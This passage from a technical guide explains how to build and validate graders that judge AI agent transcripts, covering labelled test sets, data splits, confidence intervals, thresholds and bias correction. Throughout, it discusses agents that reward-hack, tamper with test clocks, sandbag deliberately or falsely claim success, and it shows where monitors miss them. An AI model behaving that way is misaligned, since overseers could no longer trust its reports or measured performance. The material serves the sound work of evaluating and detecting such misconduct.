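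Matching also makes the negatives less typical, because they come from tasks on which agents misbehave. A grader may raise more false alarms on those tasks than on ordinary work. A team that wants to know how many false alarms to expect in use should add a second group of negatives, drawn at random from ordinary runs, and report the false-alarm rate for each group separately.

### Hard negatives

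A hard negative looks enough like a positive that a careless grader would flag it. For a misconduct grader, useful kinds include:

- **Honest failures.** The agent tries, fails and admits it.
- **Unusual but valid solutions.** The airline loophole that Opus 4.5 found is one example, if the policy really allowed it.
- **Permitted shortcuts.** The agent reads saved results instead of repeating a long calculation, and the task says that it may.

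*RH-Detect* also includes runs in which the agent solved the task legitimately despite instructions to exploit it. These runs count as negative, and they are a good test of whether a grader judges the agent's actions or its instructions.

A success grader needs both hard positive and hard negative examples, and the known mistakes of graders are a good source of them. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) classified the persistent errors of model graders on runs by phone-app agents. Some graders passed a failed run because the final screen looked right, because the agent had done part of the task, or because they overlooked a condition such as "cheapest". Others failed a successful run because the evidence was on an earlier screen or because the change left no visible trace. At the refund desk, hard negatives would be a refund for only one of two returned items or for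 the wrong order. A hard positive would be a valid refund that appears only in the payment log.

The share of hard negatives can affect the results as much as the choice of grader. Abbasi and colleagues varied only this share for the detector with a precision of 7.6%, and its precision ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%. Because the positives stayed the same, the false positive rate must have been more than three times as high at the lowest precision as at the highest.

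Suppose a grader flags 2% of ordinary negatives and 20% of hard ones. If half the negatives in the test set are hard, its false positive rate is 11%. If only 5% of the negatives in real use are hard, its false positive rate in use is 2.9%. At a base rate of 1% and a recall of 87%, precision is 7% with the first rate and 23% with the second. The team should therefore record the kind of each negative, report a false positive rate for each kind, and weight these rates by each kind's expected share of negatives in real use.

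### False success, true success and admitted failure

A test set for a grader that looks for false successes needs both true successes and admitted failures as negative examples. The table shows the refund runs that each of three simple rules would flag.

| Rule | False success | True success | Admitted failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent claims success | flagged | flagged | not flagged |
| The database holds no refund | flagged | not flagged | flagged |
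| Both of the above | flagged | not flagged | not flagged |

The first rule grades every transcript correctly if the set has no true successes, and the second does so if the set has no admitted failures. If the set contains equal numbers of all three kinds of transcript, each rule has a false positive rate of 50%.

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) built a set of simulated customer-service runs with roughly 95 false successes, 105 true successes and 105 admitted failures. The paper gives the total as 295, but these numbers add up to 305. The runs came from a larger collection with 616 false successes, 8,146 true successes and 753 admitted failures, so the nearly equal mix greatly underrepresents true successes.

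Suppose a team has 100 runs of each kind, and its grader flags 80 false successes, 5 true successes and 30 admitted failures. Its precision on this set is 80/115, or 70%. With the proportions in Advani's collection, the grader would flag about 493 false successes, 407 true successes and 226 admitted failures, for a precision of 44%. True successes would then cause more false alarms than admitted failures, even though the grader flags only 5% of them compared with 30% of admitted failures, because the collection has many more true successes.

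Advani excluded another 361 failed runs (21% of all failures in the collection) from the three groups because their closing messages were ambiguous. A grader will be given runs like these in use, so it's worth having people label some of them and reporting the results separately.

### Splitting the set

The team then divides the labelled transcripts into three parts. It uses the first to write and revise the grader's instructions, the second to choose the threshold, and the third for the final test. A grader that gives only yes-or-no verdicts doesn't need the second part.

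Choosing the threshold on the final test set makes the grader look better than it is. Suppose the team sets the threshold just above the highest score among 20 negatives. None of those 20 can then cause a false alarm, but a new negative from the same source has a 1 in 21 chance, about 5%, of scoring above them all, because it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of the 21. Abbasi and colleagues avoided this by setting a threshold that flagged 80% of the positives in their training data and leaving it unchanged for the tests.

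The earlier advice to keep all runs of a task together applies here too. Suppose a team has 40 runs with reward hacking, four from each of ten tasks, and each task has its own shortcut, such as an answer file in a particular folder. The team randomly assigns 20 runs to writing the grader's instructions and 20 to the final test. About 89% of the test runs will share a task with at least one of the runs used to write the instructions. If the team describes every shortcut it sees, the grader may catch all of those test runs. If the grader also catches half of the rest, its measured recall will be about 95%, but on new tasks it will catch only 50%. Splitting by task, with five tasks on each side, would give an estimate of around 50%.

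The effect varies in real data. Advani trained a detector on the words in the agents' closing messages, and its AUROC fell from 0.940 with a random split to 0.825 when no task appeared in both the training and test sets. On a second benchmark, where the detector used the sequence of tool calls, the AUROC fell only from 0.972 to 0.953. Abbasi and colleagues cite a study of another detector in which random splits raised the AUROC by up to 25.8 points. That detector had learned tool names, arguments and response lengths specific to particular tasks. The effect is probably smaller for model graders that follow written instructions, because they have fewer ways to memorise a task. It could still be large if the instructions include examples from the test tasks.

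An edited transcript has to stay with its original and with all other edited versions of the same run. For example, anyone who wrote instructions after reading the original refund run would already know much of the edited one.

Automatic checks for duplicates can miss such cases. *RH-Detect* groups examples by a hash of the prompt (a short code computed from its exact text) because several of its sources use the same prompt for both a hacking and a clean response. This catches identical prompts, but changing one order number gives a different hash. *RH-Detect* acknowledges that paraphrased prompts can still end up on both sides. A team that made its own transcripts can instead record each transcript's task and original run, and group by those.

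It's best to split the tasks into parts first, then match positives with negatives within each part. If the team matches first, a positive and its negative may come from different tasks, and the split can separate them. The team should also check that every part contains all the important kinds of example. In the *Occamy-1.0* audit, all four confirmed cases of reward hacking came from repeated runs of one task. A split by task would put all four in the same part and leave the others with no positives, so the team would need examples from more tasks before it could both develop and test a grader.

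## Measuring a grader against the labelled set

The team can use the test transcripts it set aside for one proper measurement. If someone adjusts the grader after reading the results, the adjusted version needs new test transcripts.

### Running the test

Before the test, the team freezes everything that can affect a verdict: the model version, the instructions, the threshold, and the program that turns each transcript into text for the grader. The program is easy to forget, but what it leaves out can change how well the grader performs. *RH-Detect* graded the same transcripts with and without the agent's reasoning. Removing the reasoning raised the AUROC of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, from 0.779 to 0.849, but lowered that of Qwen 3.5 Flash from 0.977 to 0.950.

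A hosted model can also become unavailable partway through an evaluation. Before Grok 4.1 Fast had graded the MALT runs, it was no longer available on the commercial service that *RH-Detect* used. Its overall AUROC of 0.960, which is similar to the best graders' scores, therefore excludes one of the two hardest sources.

The team also needs a rule for transcripts on which the grader returns no usable verdict. *RH-Detect* leaves them out. Llama 4 Scout gave no readable answer for 28 of 5,021 transcripts, all of them from MALT and TRACE according to the published counts. Its accuracy on those two sources is 76% if the unreadable answers are left out and 74% if they are counted as wrong. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026), which compares cheap graders with expensive ones, counts failed calls as wrong. That rule is safer if an unreadable verdict in real use would let a bad run through.

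A grader's verdict can change from one run to the next, so it's worth grading a sample twice. When Subramanian repeated 50 requests to five hosted models, the models returned the same verdict 96 to 100% of the time.

The team then publishes the four counts (positives caught and missed, negatives flagged and passed), with the true positive rate, the false positive rate and an interval for each rate.

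### How much the counts can show

For a share p observed in n transcripts, the 95% Wilson interval runs between these two values, with z = 1.96:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

It contains the true rates that are reasonably compatible with the observed count.

| Positives caught | Measured recall | 95% Wilson interval |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 28 of 32 | 88% | 72% to 95% |
| 32 of 32 | 100% | 89% to 100% |
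| 87 of 100 | 87% | 79% to 92% |
| 870 of 1,000 | 87% | 85% to 89% |

The simpler textbook formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), breaks down at the high rates that people hope for. For 32 of 32 it gives an interval of zero width, as if the grader could never miss anything, and for 31 of 32 it runs up to 103%. (Some intervals given earlier, such as 79% to 93% for 87 of 100, come from the so-called exact method, which is a little wider.)

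The Wilson formula assumes that the transcripts are independent. If the set has several runs per task, the team can resample whole tasks instead. It draws as many tasks as the set contains, with replacement, keeps all the runs of each drawn task and calculates the recall. After about 2,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the recalls form the interval. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* uses this method, drawing tasks separately within each of its source benchmarks. If the grader's recall is perfect, resampling gives no useful interval, because every resample has perfect recall too.

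Comparing two graders on the same transcripts requires a different calculation, which uses only the transcripts that exactly one grader gets right. Most transcripts are easy for both graders, so they don't help show which is better. If grader A alone is right on 12 transcripts and grader B alone on 4, this is only weak evidence that A is better, because two equally good graders would produce a split at least this uneven about 8% of the time.

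### Choosing the threshold

The team chooses the threshold on the second part of the set, before the final test, by putting a price on each kind of error. The table shows an invented grader at three thresholds, used on 10,000 runs of which 100 contain misconduct. Reading one false alarm costs 1 unit, and the last three columns give the total cost for different prices of a missed case. (The time spent on correct alarms is too small here to matter.)

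| Threshold | True / false positive rate | Misses | False alarms | A miss costs 10 | A miss costs 100 | A miss costs 500 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Low | 95% / 20% | 5 | 1,980 | 2,030 | 2,480 | **4,480** |
| Middle | 87% / 5% | 13 | 495 | 625 | **1,795** | 6,995 |
| High | 60% / 1% | 40 | 99 | **499** | 4,099 | 20,099 |

Each threshold is cheapest at one of the three prices. A rough estimate of the price is enough here, because the middle threshold stays cheapest at any price between about 15 and 186 units.

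A team that can't estimate the harm of a missed case can start from the number of false alarms it has time to read. METR estimated that its staff could handle a false positive rate of about 5% during an evaluation of a new model, and reports its graders' recall at that rate.

If the grader's scores were accurate probabilities, the team could calculate the threshold instead of searching for it. If a miss were 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the team would flag any run with a probability of misconduct above 1/101, or about 1%. But if a grader's probabilities are accurate on a test set where half the runs are positive, they will be much too high when only 1% of runs are positive. The exact threshold also matters less for some graders. METR found that its graders rarely gave scores between 0 and 10, so moving the threshold within that range would change few verdicts.

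### Breaking down the results and reading the errors

A grader can have low overall error rates and still be useless on one kind of transcript, so the team should report both error rates for each source, task family and kind of failure, with the count for each group. Rates from small groups are imprecise. In *RH-Detect*, Qwen 3.5 Flash was weakest on examples of tampering with the test environment. It got 72% of them right, but there were at most 43, so the Wilson interval runs from 57% to 83%.

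Next, somebody reads the errors, all of them if possible. An apparent error can be a wrong reference label, a verdict the program failed to parse, a case where the grader never received the deciding evidence, or a misjudgement. The grader's stated reason often helps to tell these apart. For example, a grader based on o4-mini gave a score of 0 to the run with the tampered clock, described earlier, and its stated reason was that the agent had not interfered with any timers. The grader counted such interference as cheating but missed it in this run, so rewriting the rubric wouldn't help much with this kind of error.

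Running several graders on the same transcripts helps a team decide which ones to read first. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* identified the runs that at least four of five grading methods got wrong. There were 48 with GPT-5 mini as the underlying model and 78 with Qwen2.5-VL-72B, but only 22 runs were in both groups. A team should start by rechecking the labels of runs that most graders get wrong, because either the label is wrong, the run is ambiguous, or the graders share a weakness.

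### Results for success graders

AgentRewardBench (2025) is an early test set of this kind, with expert labels for 1,302 runs by web agents on five benchmarks. (The similarly named Agent-RewardBench is a different project.) Its grader answers separate questions about whether the agent succeeded, caused side effects, took unnecessary actions or repeated the same actions in a loop.

Subramanian includes AgentRewardBench in a larger comparison of 14 "decision models", which return a probability for a fixed question without writing any text, and four ordinary language models. The main results are about single answers, not agent runs. Five of the decision models were statistically indistinguishable from GPT-5.6 without reasoning at picking the best of two or four answers. On long inputs, even the strongest trailed GPT-5.6 by 10 to 12 points. A cheap grader that does well on short answers therefore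 needs a separate test on full transcripts.

#### Phone agents

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* uses 931 runs by agents operating Android apps, of which 492 succeeded and 439 failed. Two to four graduate students labelled each run independently, agreed in 88.4% of pairs, and settled the rest by discussion. The benchmark tests six grading methods, each with five underlying models.

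Accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%. Passing every run would give 53%. The simplest method uses the task, the agent's actions and up to 48 evenly spaced screenshots. It was the most accurate method with three of the five models and within 1.2 points of the most accurate with the other two. It reached 90.9% with Gemini 3 Flash and 90.8% with GPT-5 mini, a difference of about one run. The grader adapted from AgentRewardBench scored between 82.8% and 89.3%. One of the weakest methods used only the final screen.

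The form of the evidence also affected accuracy. At about the same cost, GPT-5 mini was right on 91.2% of runs when given 16 fairly sharp screenshots and on 86.6% when given 192 blurry ones.

Graders with the same accuracy can make different kinds of errors. On one of the source benchmarks, GPT-5.2 and Qwen2.5-VL-72B were both 88.8% accurate, but 93.7% of the runs GPT-5.2 passed were real successes, compared with 80.2% for Qwen. Nearly all methods shared 48 errors with GPT-5 mini, of which 30 were good runs marked as failures. With Qwen, they shared 78 errors, of which 71 were bad runs marked as successes. A developer who uses the verdicts to reward an agent in training would probably prefer the stricter grader, because passing a bad run rewards the agent for a failure.

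Strictness alone does little to help a grader rank agents correctly. Across the 30 combinations of method and model, a grader's F1 correlated strongly with how closely its ranking of agents matched the human ranking (rank correlation 0.90), but its precision did not (0.00). A grader can have high precision by passing only the most obvious successes.

#### Graders that can inspect the environment

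All these graders work from a record of the run. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets the grader gather its own evidence. It contains 516 runs from 155 tasks in web research, file systems, databases and office software. For the file, database and office tasks, a program replays the agent's actions to restore the final state, so the grader can query the database or open the spreadsheet. For the research tasks, the grader can search the web.

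Giving the graders tools raised F1 from 59.0% to 72.4% for GPT-5 mini and from 64.5% to 77.3% for DeepSeek V3.2. GPT-5 mini gained 31 points on PowerPoint tasks but only 2 on database tasks, possibly because the transcript of a database task already contains most of what the grader needs. By contrast, GPT-5 mini did slightly worse at its highest reasoning setting than at the medium one.

Shi and colleagues' results don't quite support their claim that their graders with tools consistently beat the best graders without them. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1% from the transcript alone, higher than GPT-5 mini with tools and only about 2 points below DeepSeek.

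F1 also makes the results hard to interpret. On a set with equal numbers of successes and failures, a grader that passes everything gets an F1 of 67%, and GPT-5 without tools got 61.0%. GPT-5 may still be more accurate than a grader that passes everything, because F1 doesn't count bad runs that were correctly failed, so a strict grader can score low even if most of its verdicts are right. The two error rates would show whether this happened.

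The labels are weakest for 27 of the web research runs, where they come from a majority vote of six language models. Two of those models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are also among the graders tested. People checked the labels for the file, database and office tasks.

#### False successes

Advani tested whether graders can tell false successes from true ones in customer-service runs, where the state of the database determines whether the task was done. Five language models each judged about 200 runs from the set described earlier, under several conditions. The table gives the AUROC.

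| What the grader received | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | The other models |
|---|---:|---:|
| The whole run | 0.576 | 0.478 to 0.573 |
| The run without the closing message | 0.640 | 0.521 to 0.554 |
| The run and a checklist | 0.576 | 0.494 to 0.538 |
| No text written by the agent, only requests, tool calls and results | 0.605 | 0.479 to 0.550 |
| The run, with an instruction to go turn by turn | 0.590 | 0.458 to 0.535 |
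| The run and the full task specification | 0.632 | 0.528 to 0.529 |

Most of these scores are close to chance. Even the best, 0.640, has an approximate 95% interval of 0.56 to 0.72, and it is the highest of 28 results, so chance probably raised it a bit. The differences between conditions are too small to show which condition helps.

Advani's explanation is that the graders trust a confident closing message. Two results fit this. Sonnet improved when that message was missing, and all five models rated honest failures as more likely to be failures than they did false successes. But this can't be the whole explanation, because hiding everything the agent wrote didn't help much.

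The set-up may have made the graders look worse than they are. The general instructions told them to output only a verdict and a confidence level, which left models without built-in reasoning no room to work through the run. The study's standard text format also cuts tool results off after 300 characters. If the graders received that format, some of the deciding evidence was missing. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones need to be tested separately.

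Advani's simple word-based detectors did clearly better than the language models, with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 on new tasks. But they don't transfer well to a new kind of business. Detectors trained on airline runs and tested on shop runs, or the reverse, had an average AUROC of 0.66 to 0.70.

The study claims that the detector finds four to eight times as many false successes as the best language model for the same amount of human reading, but it compares results from sets with different shares of false successes. When each flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, the detector caught 72% of false successes and the language model 13%. The share of false successes in a set equals precision times flag rate divided by recall. The published figures give 0.50 × 0.10 / 0.72, or 7%, for the detector's set, and 0.58 × 0.10 / 0.13, or 45%, for the language model's. If 45% of runs are false successes,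 even a perfect grader can catch only 22% of them by flagging a tenth of the runs. The language model's 13% is therefore out of a possible 22%, and the claimed ratio means very little. The difference in AUROC is unaffected, because AUROC doesn't depend on the share of false successes.

A second experiment, with agents that operate personal apps such as email and shopping, has a more basic flaw. Advani asked the language models whether the agent had completed its task, then measured how well their answers separated false successes from honest failures. Neither kind of run completed the task, so a perfect grader would answer "no" with full confidence every time, and its AUROC would be 0.5. The best measured value, 0.54, is therefore not evidence that the graders failed.

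### Results for misconduct graders

METR's graders read each MALT transcript in chunks, with the first five messages repeated in every chunk so that the task is always visible, and give a score from 0 to 10. The best results, all from models of 2025, were:

| | Reward hacking | Sandbagging |
|---|---:|---:|
| AUROC | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| True positive rate at a 5% false positive rate | 0.87 | 0.78 |

GPT-5 was the best grader. METR gave every model the same instructions and didn't refine them, and it suspects this is why the Claude models did rather badly.

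The 0.87 detection rate is based on few examples. METR lists 103 natural examples of reward hacking. If it used all of them, the grader caught about 90, and the Wilson interval is 80% to 92%. The interval should be somewhat wider, because a few runs account for two examples each and others may share a task. The false positive rate is much more precise, because it is based on 1,014 reviewed benign runs. Those runs contain no labelled misbehaviour of any kind, and the headline figures leave out runs with other problems, so a grader for reward hacking would not score worse for also flagging sabotage.

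The labelled set has far more positives for sandbagging, but nearly all come from agents that METR instructed to underperform, so the 0.78 mostly describes those. Hiding the agent's reasoning made the sandbagging graders noticeably worse but hardly affected the reward-hacking graders. A hack usually shows up in the code, whereas a deliberate mistake can look like an accidental one unless the agent mentions its intention. However, only a few of the reward-hacking runs had visible reasoning, so the evidence that hiding it hardly matters for those graders is weak.

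These graders missed some blatant cases, such as the tampered clock, and the averages don't show this. METR concludes that such graders are useful where people can review some false alarms, but not yet where almost no false alarms are acceptable.

#### How pooling hides a weakness

*RH-Detect* reports a best overall AUROC of 0.962, for Qwen 3.5 Flash on 5,021 transcripts from six sources. Four of the sources consist mainly of short responses to a single request. The other two, MALT and TRACE, contain long runs with tool calls but supply only 19% of the transcripts. The table compares them with the other four sources at the same threshold.

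| Grader | Accuracy, other four sources | Accuracy, MALT and TRACE | Change in accuracy | Change in recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 96.1% | 80.2% | −15.9 points | −24.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.9% | 82.5% | −13.4 points | −28.4 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 91.9% | 81.2% | −10.7 points | −25.9 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 88.3% | 76.2% | −12.1 points | −28.3 points |
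| GPT-5 Nano | 73.6% | 83.0% | +9.4 points | −15.3 points |

GPT-5 Nano seems to be the exception, but it also caught fewer hacks on MALT and TRACE. Its accuracy rose because it raised far fewer false alarms there. The published differences imply a false positive rate of about 7% on these two sources and 42% on the others. Gemini and the two Llama models had slightly lower false positive rates on MALT and TRACE, so they lost accuracy only because they missed more hacks. Accuracy alone does not distinguish missed hacks from false alarms.

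Qwen's overall accuracy of 93.1% is the average of 96.1% and 80.2%, weighted by the number of transcripts. The weakness is even harder to see in AUROC, which compares every positive with every negative, including those from other sources. Suppose a grader scores hacks from an easy source at 90 and clean runs from that source at 10, but gives every run from a hard source a 50. It can't tell hacks from clean runs in the hard source, yet hard hacks (50) still score above easy clean runs (10), and easy hacks (90) score above hard clean runs (50). If the hard source supplies a fifth of the positives and a fifth of the negatives, only 4% of the comparisons are between two hard runs. These are ties, which each count as half, so the pooled AUROC is 0.98.

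The real data is close to this. By the published counts, about 71% of the comparisons behind the pooled AUROC are between a hack and a clean run from different sources, and fewer than 2% are between two transcripts from MALT or two from TRACE. *RH-Detect* therefore also gives the average of the six separate AUROCs, which is 0.943 for Qwen. Pooling can also lower a grader's AUROC. GPT-5 Nano averages 0.857 but has a pooled AUROC of 0.817, possibly because its scores are higher on some sources than on others.

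Nobody knows yet why the graders do worse on MALT and TRACE. The drop also appears in AUROC, so a badly placed threshold can't be the whole reason. The sources differ in length, tool use, types of hack, how people produced the examples and who checked the labels, which makes the effects of these differences hard to separate. *RH-Detect* also joins the messages together without marking who wrote them, which could contribute to the drop. This probably matters little for one question and one answer, but in a long run it can make it hard to tell what the agent claimed from what a tool returned. Regrading the same MALT runs with the speakers marked would test this. Isolating the effect of length would require short and long runs of the same tasks with the same kinds of hack.

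#### Training with one source held out

*RH-Detect* also trained a grader, Qwen3.5-4B, on five of the six sources and tested it on the one left out, for each source in turn. The average AUROC rose from 0.859 to 0.895. The individual results were uneven:

| Source left out of training | AUROC before training | AUROC after training |
|---|---:|---:|
| Jozdien (code and literary questions) | 0.745 | 0.984 |
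| MALT | 0.881 | 0.937 |
| Countdown-Code | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| TRACE | 0.716 | 0.742 |
| Matonski (computing tasks) | 0.977 | 0.982 |
| School of Reward Hacks | 0.869 | 0.729 |

When the test transcripts came from the same sources as the training data, the AUROC was 0.997. That result alone would have made the problem look solved. The two tests differ in a few other details, but results from a random split within familiar sources are clearly poor evidence of performance on a new source.

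On TRACE, training made the grader's probabilities much worse even though its AUROC improved slightly. Its average log loss, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes, rose from 0.82 to 3.71, and its accuracy stayed just under 58%. So a threshold chosen before training may no longer work, even if AUROC has risen.

The experiment used one small model with input limited to 4,096 tokens. A program cut the middle out of longer inputs, which removed much of the evidence from the long runs. The results for MALT and TRACE therefore can't show how well a trained grader would do with complete transcripts.

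### Which results can be compared

Graders tested on the same transcripts in the same study can usually be ranked, within the limits of the sample. Across studies, even nearly identical scores may not be comparable. For example, METR reports 0.96 for reward hacking and *RH-Detect* reports 0.962, but METR's positives are natural agent runs, while most of those in *RH-Detect* are short responses. On MALT and TRACE together, the best AUROC in *RH-Detect* is 0.902. Even the MALT portions differ, because *RH-Detect* counts prompted sabotage as reward hacking and leaves out the longest transcripts.

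The 91% accuracy on phone runs and Advani's 0.64 don't contradict each other either. The phone benchmark includes all kinds of failures, many of them obvious. Advani kept only failures in which the agent claimed success, and tested older models on them.

Two tests can use the same dataset and still disagree. Deshpande and colleagues, who built TRACE, measured a macro-F1 of 45% for GPT-5.2 on single sessions. *RH-Detect* reports a combined accuracy of 80.2% for Qwen 3.5 Flash on TRACE and MALT. Even with a perfect score on MALT, the model must have been right on at least 64% of the TRACE sessions to reach that figure. If about half the sessions in each test contained hacks, 64% accuracy implies a macro-F1 of at least about 58%. So Qwen, the cheaper model, apparently did better on the same material. The instructions, input format or scoring probably account for much of that gap, and these are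 as important to report as the model's name.

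## Applying the grader to new agents

Once a team has measured a grader's error rates, it can use them to correct the success rate that the grader reports for runs nobody has labelled. The runs that the grader passes are a mixture of real successes and failures that it missed:

observed rate = true rate × TPR + (1 − true rate) × FPR

TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen formula, which dates from 1978 and was meant for screening tests:

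true rate = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

The success grader in the opening table passed 90% of successful runs and 20% of failed ones. If it passes 55% of a new agent's runs, the agent's true success rate is (0.55 − 0.20)/(0.90 − 0.20), or 50%.

Suppose the grader also passes 55% of a second agent's runs, but passes 35% of that agent's failures because they look more convincing. The second agent's true success rate is then 0.20/0.55, or about 36%. The two agents have the same raw pass rate, although their true rates are 14 points apart. A team that corrected both with the first agent's error rates would still get 50% for each.

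*Catching One in Five* (2026), which studies graders of transaction agents in real use, argues for using a grader's measured miss rate to correct the reported quality, rather than just reporting the two together. That seems right if the miss rate applies to the runs in question, but this is difficult to establish.

### How uncertain the corrected rate is

The error rates are estimates too, and the correction magnifies their uncertainty. Lee and colleagues give a variance formula from which the approximate 95% margin is

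1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + θ² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁) / (TPR − FPR)

Here p is the observed rate on n new runs, θ is the corrected rate, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of labelled failures and successes. With 100 of each and 1,000 new runs, the corrected rate of 50% has an interval of about 42% to 58%. The raw rate of 55% has a narrower interval, 52% to 58%, but it excludes the true rate.

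Grading more runs shrinks only the first term under the root, so the margin stays at about 7 points even with unlimited runs. The team could get the same margin without the grader by labelling 200 random runs of the new agent. So in this example, the correction saves work only if the team can reuse its labels for several agents.

Lee and colleagues tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two chatbots' answers. They used a tenth of the human votes to measure the error rates of GPT-4.1-mini, then corrected its estimates of six models' win rates. The correction reduced the bias for all six. The intervals contained the true rate 95% to 99% of the time but were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. None of the seven graders tested on this benchmark was accurate enough to make the correction more precise than using the same number of human labels directly, though GPT-4.1-mini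 was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

The formula gives a negative rate if the observed rate is below the false positive rate, and a rate above 100% if it is above the true positive rate. For example, if the refund grader passes 15% of an agent's runs, the corrected rate is −7%. This can happen by chance, or because the grader's true and false positive rates are different for this agent. If those two rates are equal, the grader's verdicts contain no information about success, and the formula divides by zero.

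Having too few labels can push a corrected rate below zero. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one collection had only 3 labelled examples for estimating the false positive rate, and three of its four corrected rates were below zero.

Many studies replace negative corrected rates with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this when comparing reviews of scientific papers, using a grader to decide whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. In testing, the grader had recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of 94 others, so any observed rate below 3.2% became zero. The study's intervals are a good model, because each of 10,000 repetitions redraws both the papers and the two error rates. But a corrected rate of zero looks like a finding that there were no cases, so it's best to print the uncorrected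 rate beside it.

Correcting for a grader's errors is especially hard when misconduct is rare. Suppose a grader with a true positive rate of 87% and a false positive rate of 5% flags 6% of an agent's runs. The corrected misconduct rate is 1.2%. If the false positive rate is really 4%, the corrected rate rises to 2.4%, and if the false positive rate is really 6%, the corrected rate falls to zero.

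### When the error rates don't carry over

The correction still works when the new agent's success rate differs from the old one's, as long as the grader treats the new agent's successes and failures as it treated the old one's. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) tested this assumption on 35 public submissions of one coding agent, run with different models and settings. Three graders received the issue and the agent's patch for 250 tasks, and the reference label came from running the tests. Li chose 20 pairs of successive versions in advance.

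For each pair, Li first compared the measured improvement with the true improvement using the raw verdicts for both versions. Li then corrected the new version's rate using error rates measured on the old version.

| Grader | False positive rate, median and range across agents | Mean error, raw | Mean error, corrected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 66% (8 to 95%) | 3.3 points | 20.3 points |
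| GPT-5 mini | 66% (10 to 90%) | 2.9 points | 21.8 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40% (2 to 69%) | 5.1 points | 16.5 points |

The correction made the comparison worse in 59 of 60 cases, and 35% of the corrected rates had to be cut off at 0 or 100%. The raw rates were inflated for both versions, so much of the inflation cancelled out in the difference between them. The correction lost this cancellation and divided any change in the error rates by TPR − FPR. The median TPR − FPR was between 0.19 and 0.38, depending on the grader, so the division multiplied mistakes by roughly three to five.

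The correction increased the error by a factor of 5.2. Some of this increase was due to noise. In simulations where the grader's errors depended on the task and the outcome but not on the agent, the correction still increased the error by a factor of 1.7 on average.

On the same tasks, the graders also accepted failed patches from stronger agents more often than from weaker ones. The rank correlation between an agent's success rate and how often the graders accepted its failed patches averaged 0.82. Li found the same pattern in eight configurations of another coding agent. A grader tested on older agents may therefore accept too many failed attempts by newer, stronger ones.

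The grader, GPT-6 Sol, also ranked two customer-service agents in the wrong order, for a different reason. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's true success rate on shop tasks was 9 points higher than GPT-4o's, but the grader put GPT-4o 18 points ahead. The shop's policy told agents not to call a tool and reply to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation, but the reference label depends only on the database, so the violations didn't affect it. The grader rejected 350 successful Claude conversations and mentioned this rule in its stated reason for about a third of them. It was arguably right about the policy, but it was measuring something different from the reference label.

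This is a preprint by one author, and the study plan is in a private repository, so outsiders can't check that it came before the results. The test-based labels are also imperfect. In a sample of failed patches that most graders had accepted, a separate model disagreed with the "failed" label 23% of the time, though not more often for stronger agents. The effect also varies a lot: on web-agent runs with expert labels, the correction raised the mean error only from 4.3 to 6.7 points.

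In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found that correcting two models' scores with the same error rates can rank them in the wrong order. On biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the corrected difference was −33 points with one grader and −22 with another, and both 95% intervals excluded zero. The raw verdicts also had the wrong sign, but were off by less. Fiedler recommends measuring TPR − FPR separately for each model and publishing the difference between the models with an interval. If the interval excludes zero, sharing the error rates isn't defensible. An interval that includes zero is only weak evidence that sharing them is safe, because on mathematics questions the shared correction still produced a false difference of 6 to 9 points.

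### Labelling a sample of the new runs

Prediction-powered inference avoids the assumption because people label a random sample of the new agent's own runs. The simplest version starts with the grader's rate on all the runs, then adds the average of the human label minus the grader's verdict on the sample.

Suppose the second agent has 1,000 runs and the grader passes 550. People label a random 100 of these runs and pass 38, while the grader passes 58 of the same 100. The grader's pass rate on the sample is 20 points too high, so the agent's estimated true pass rate is 55 − 20 = 35%.

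A refinement called PPI++ gives the grader a weight w:

estimate = human rate on the sample + w × (grader's rate on all runs − grader's rate on the sample)

A weight of 1 gives the simple version, and a weight of 0 ignores the grader. For this agent, the grader hardly helps at a weight of 1. The best weight is about 0.5, which gives an estimate of 36.5% with a margin of error of about 8 points, compared with 9 for the 100 human labels alone.

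The gains in published tests are similarly modest. When Li simulated labelling both versions' patches on 80 tasks, the interval for the improvement was 14.9 points wide with labels alone, 19.8 with the simple version of the method and 14.2 with PPI++. The gain was small partly because two versions of an agent mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks, so the grader has to be right on the few tasks where they differ. On the web-agent runs, PPI++ narrowed the interval by 13%.

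So the main benefit is protection against bias. In Fiedler's biology comparison, PPI++ got the direction right, but its estimates of about 14 to 15 points were much too high. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, simulated four agents whose runs differed in ways that affected the grader. Using one correction for all the agents was off by up to 25 points and never produced the right ranking in 250 repetitions. A method related to prediction-powered inference, which used a random sample of human labels, kept the average bias below 0.3 points for every agent.

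A team might instead measure error rates for each kind of run and reweight them for the new agent. Ameur and colleagues simulated this with 48 kinds, defined by length, task family and number of tool calls. With 600 labels, only 21% of the new runs were of a kind with enough labelled examples. Even with 4,800 labels, the average error was 7.7 points, while labelling a random 12% of the new runs reduced it to about 2 points.

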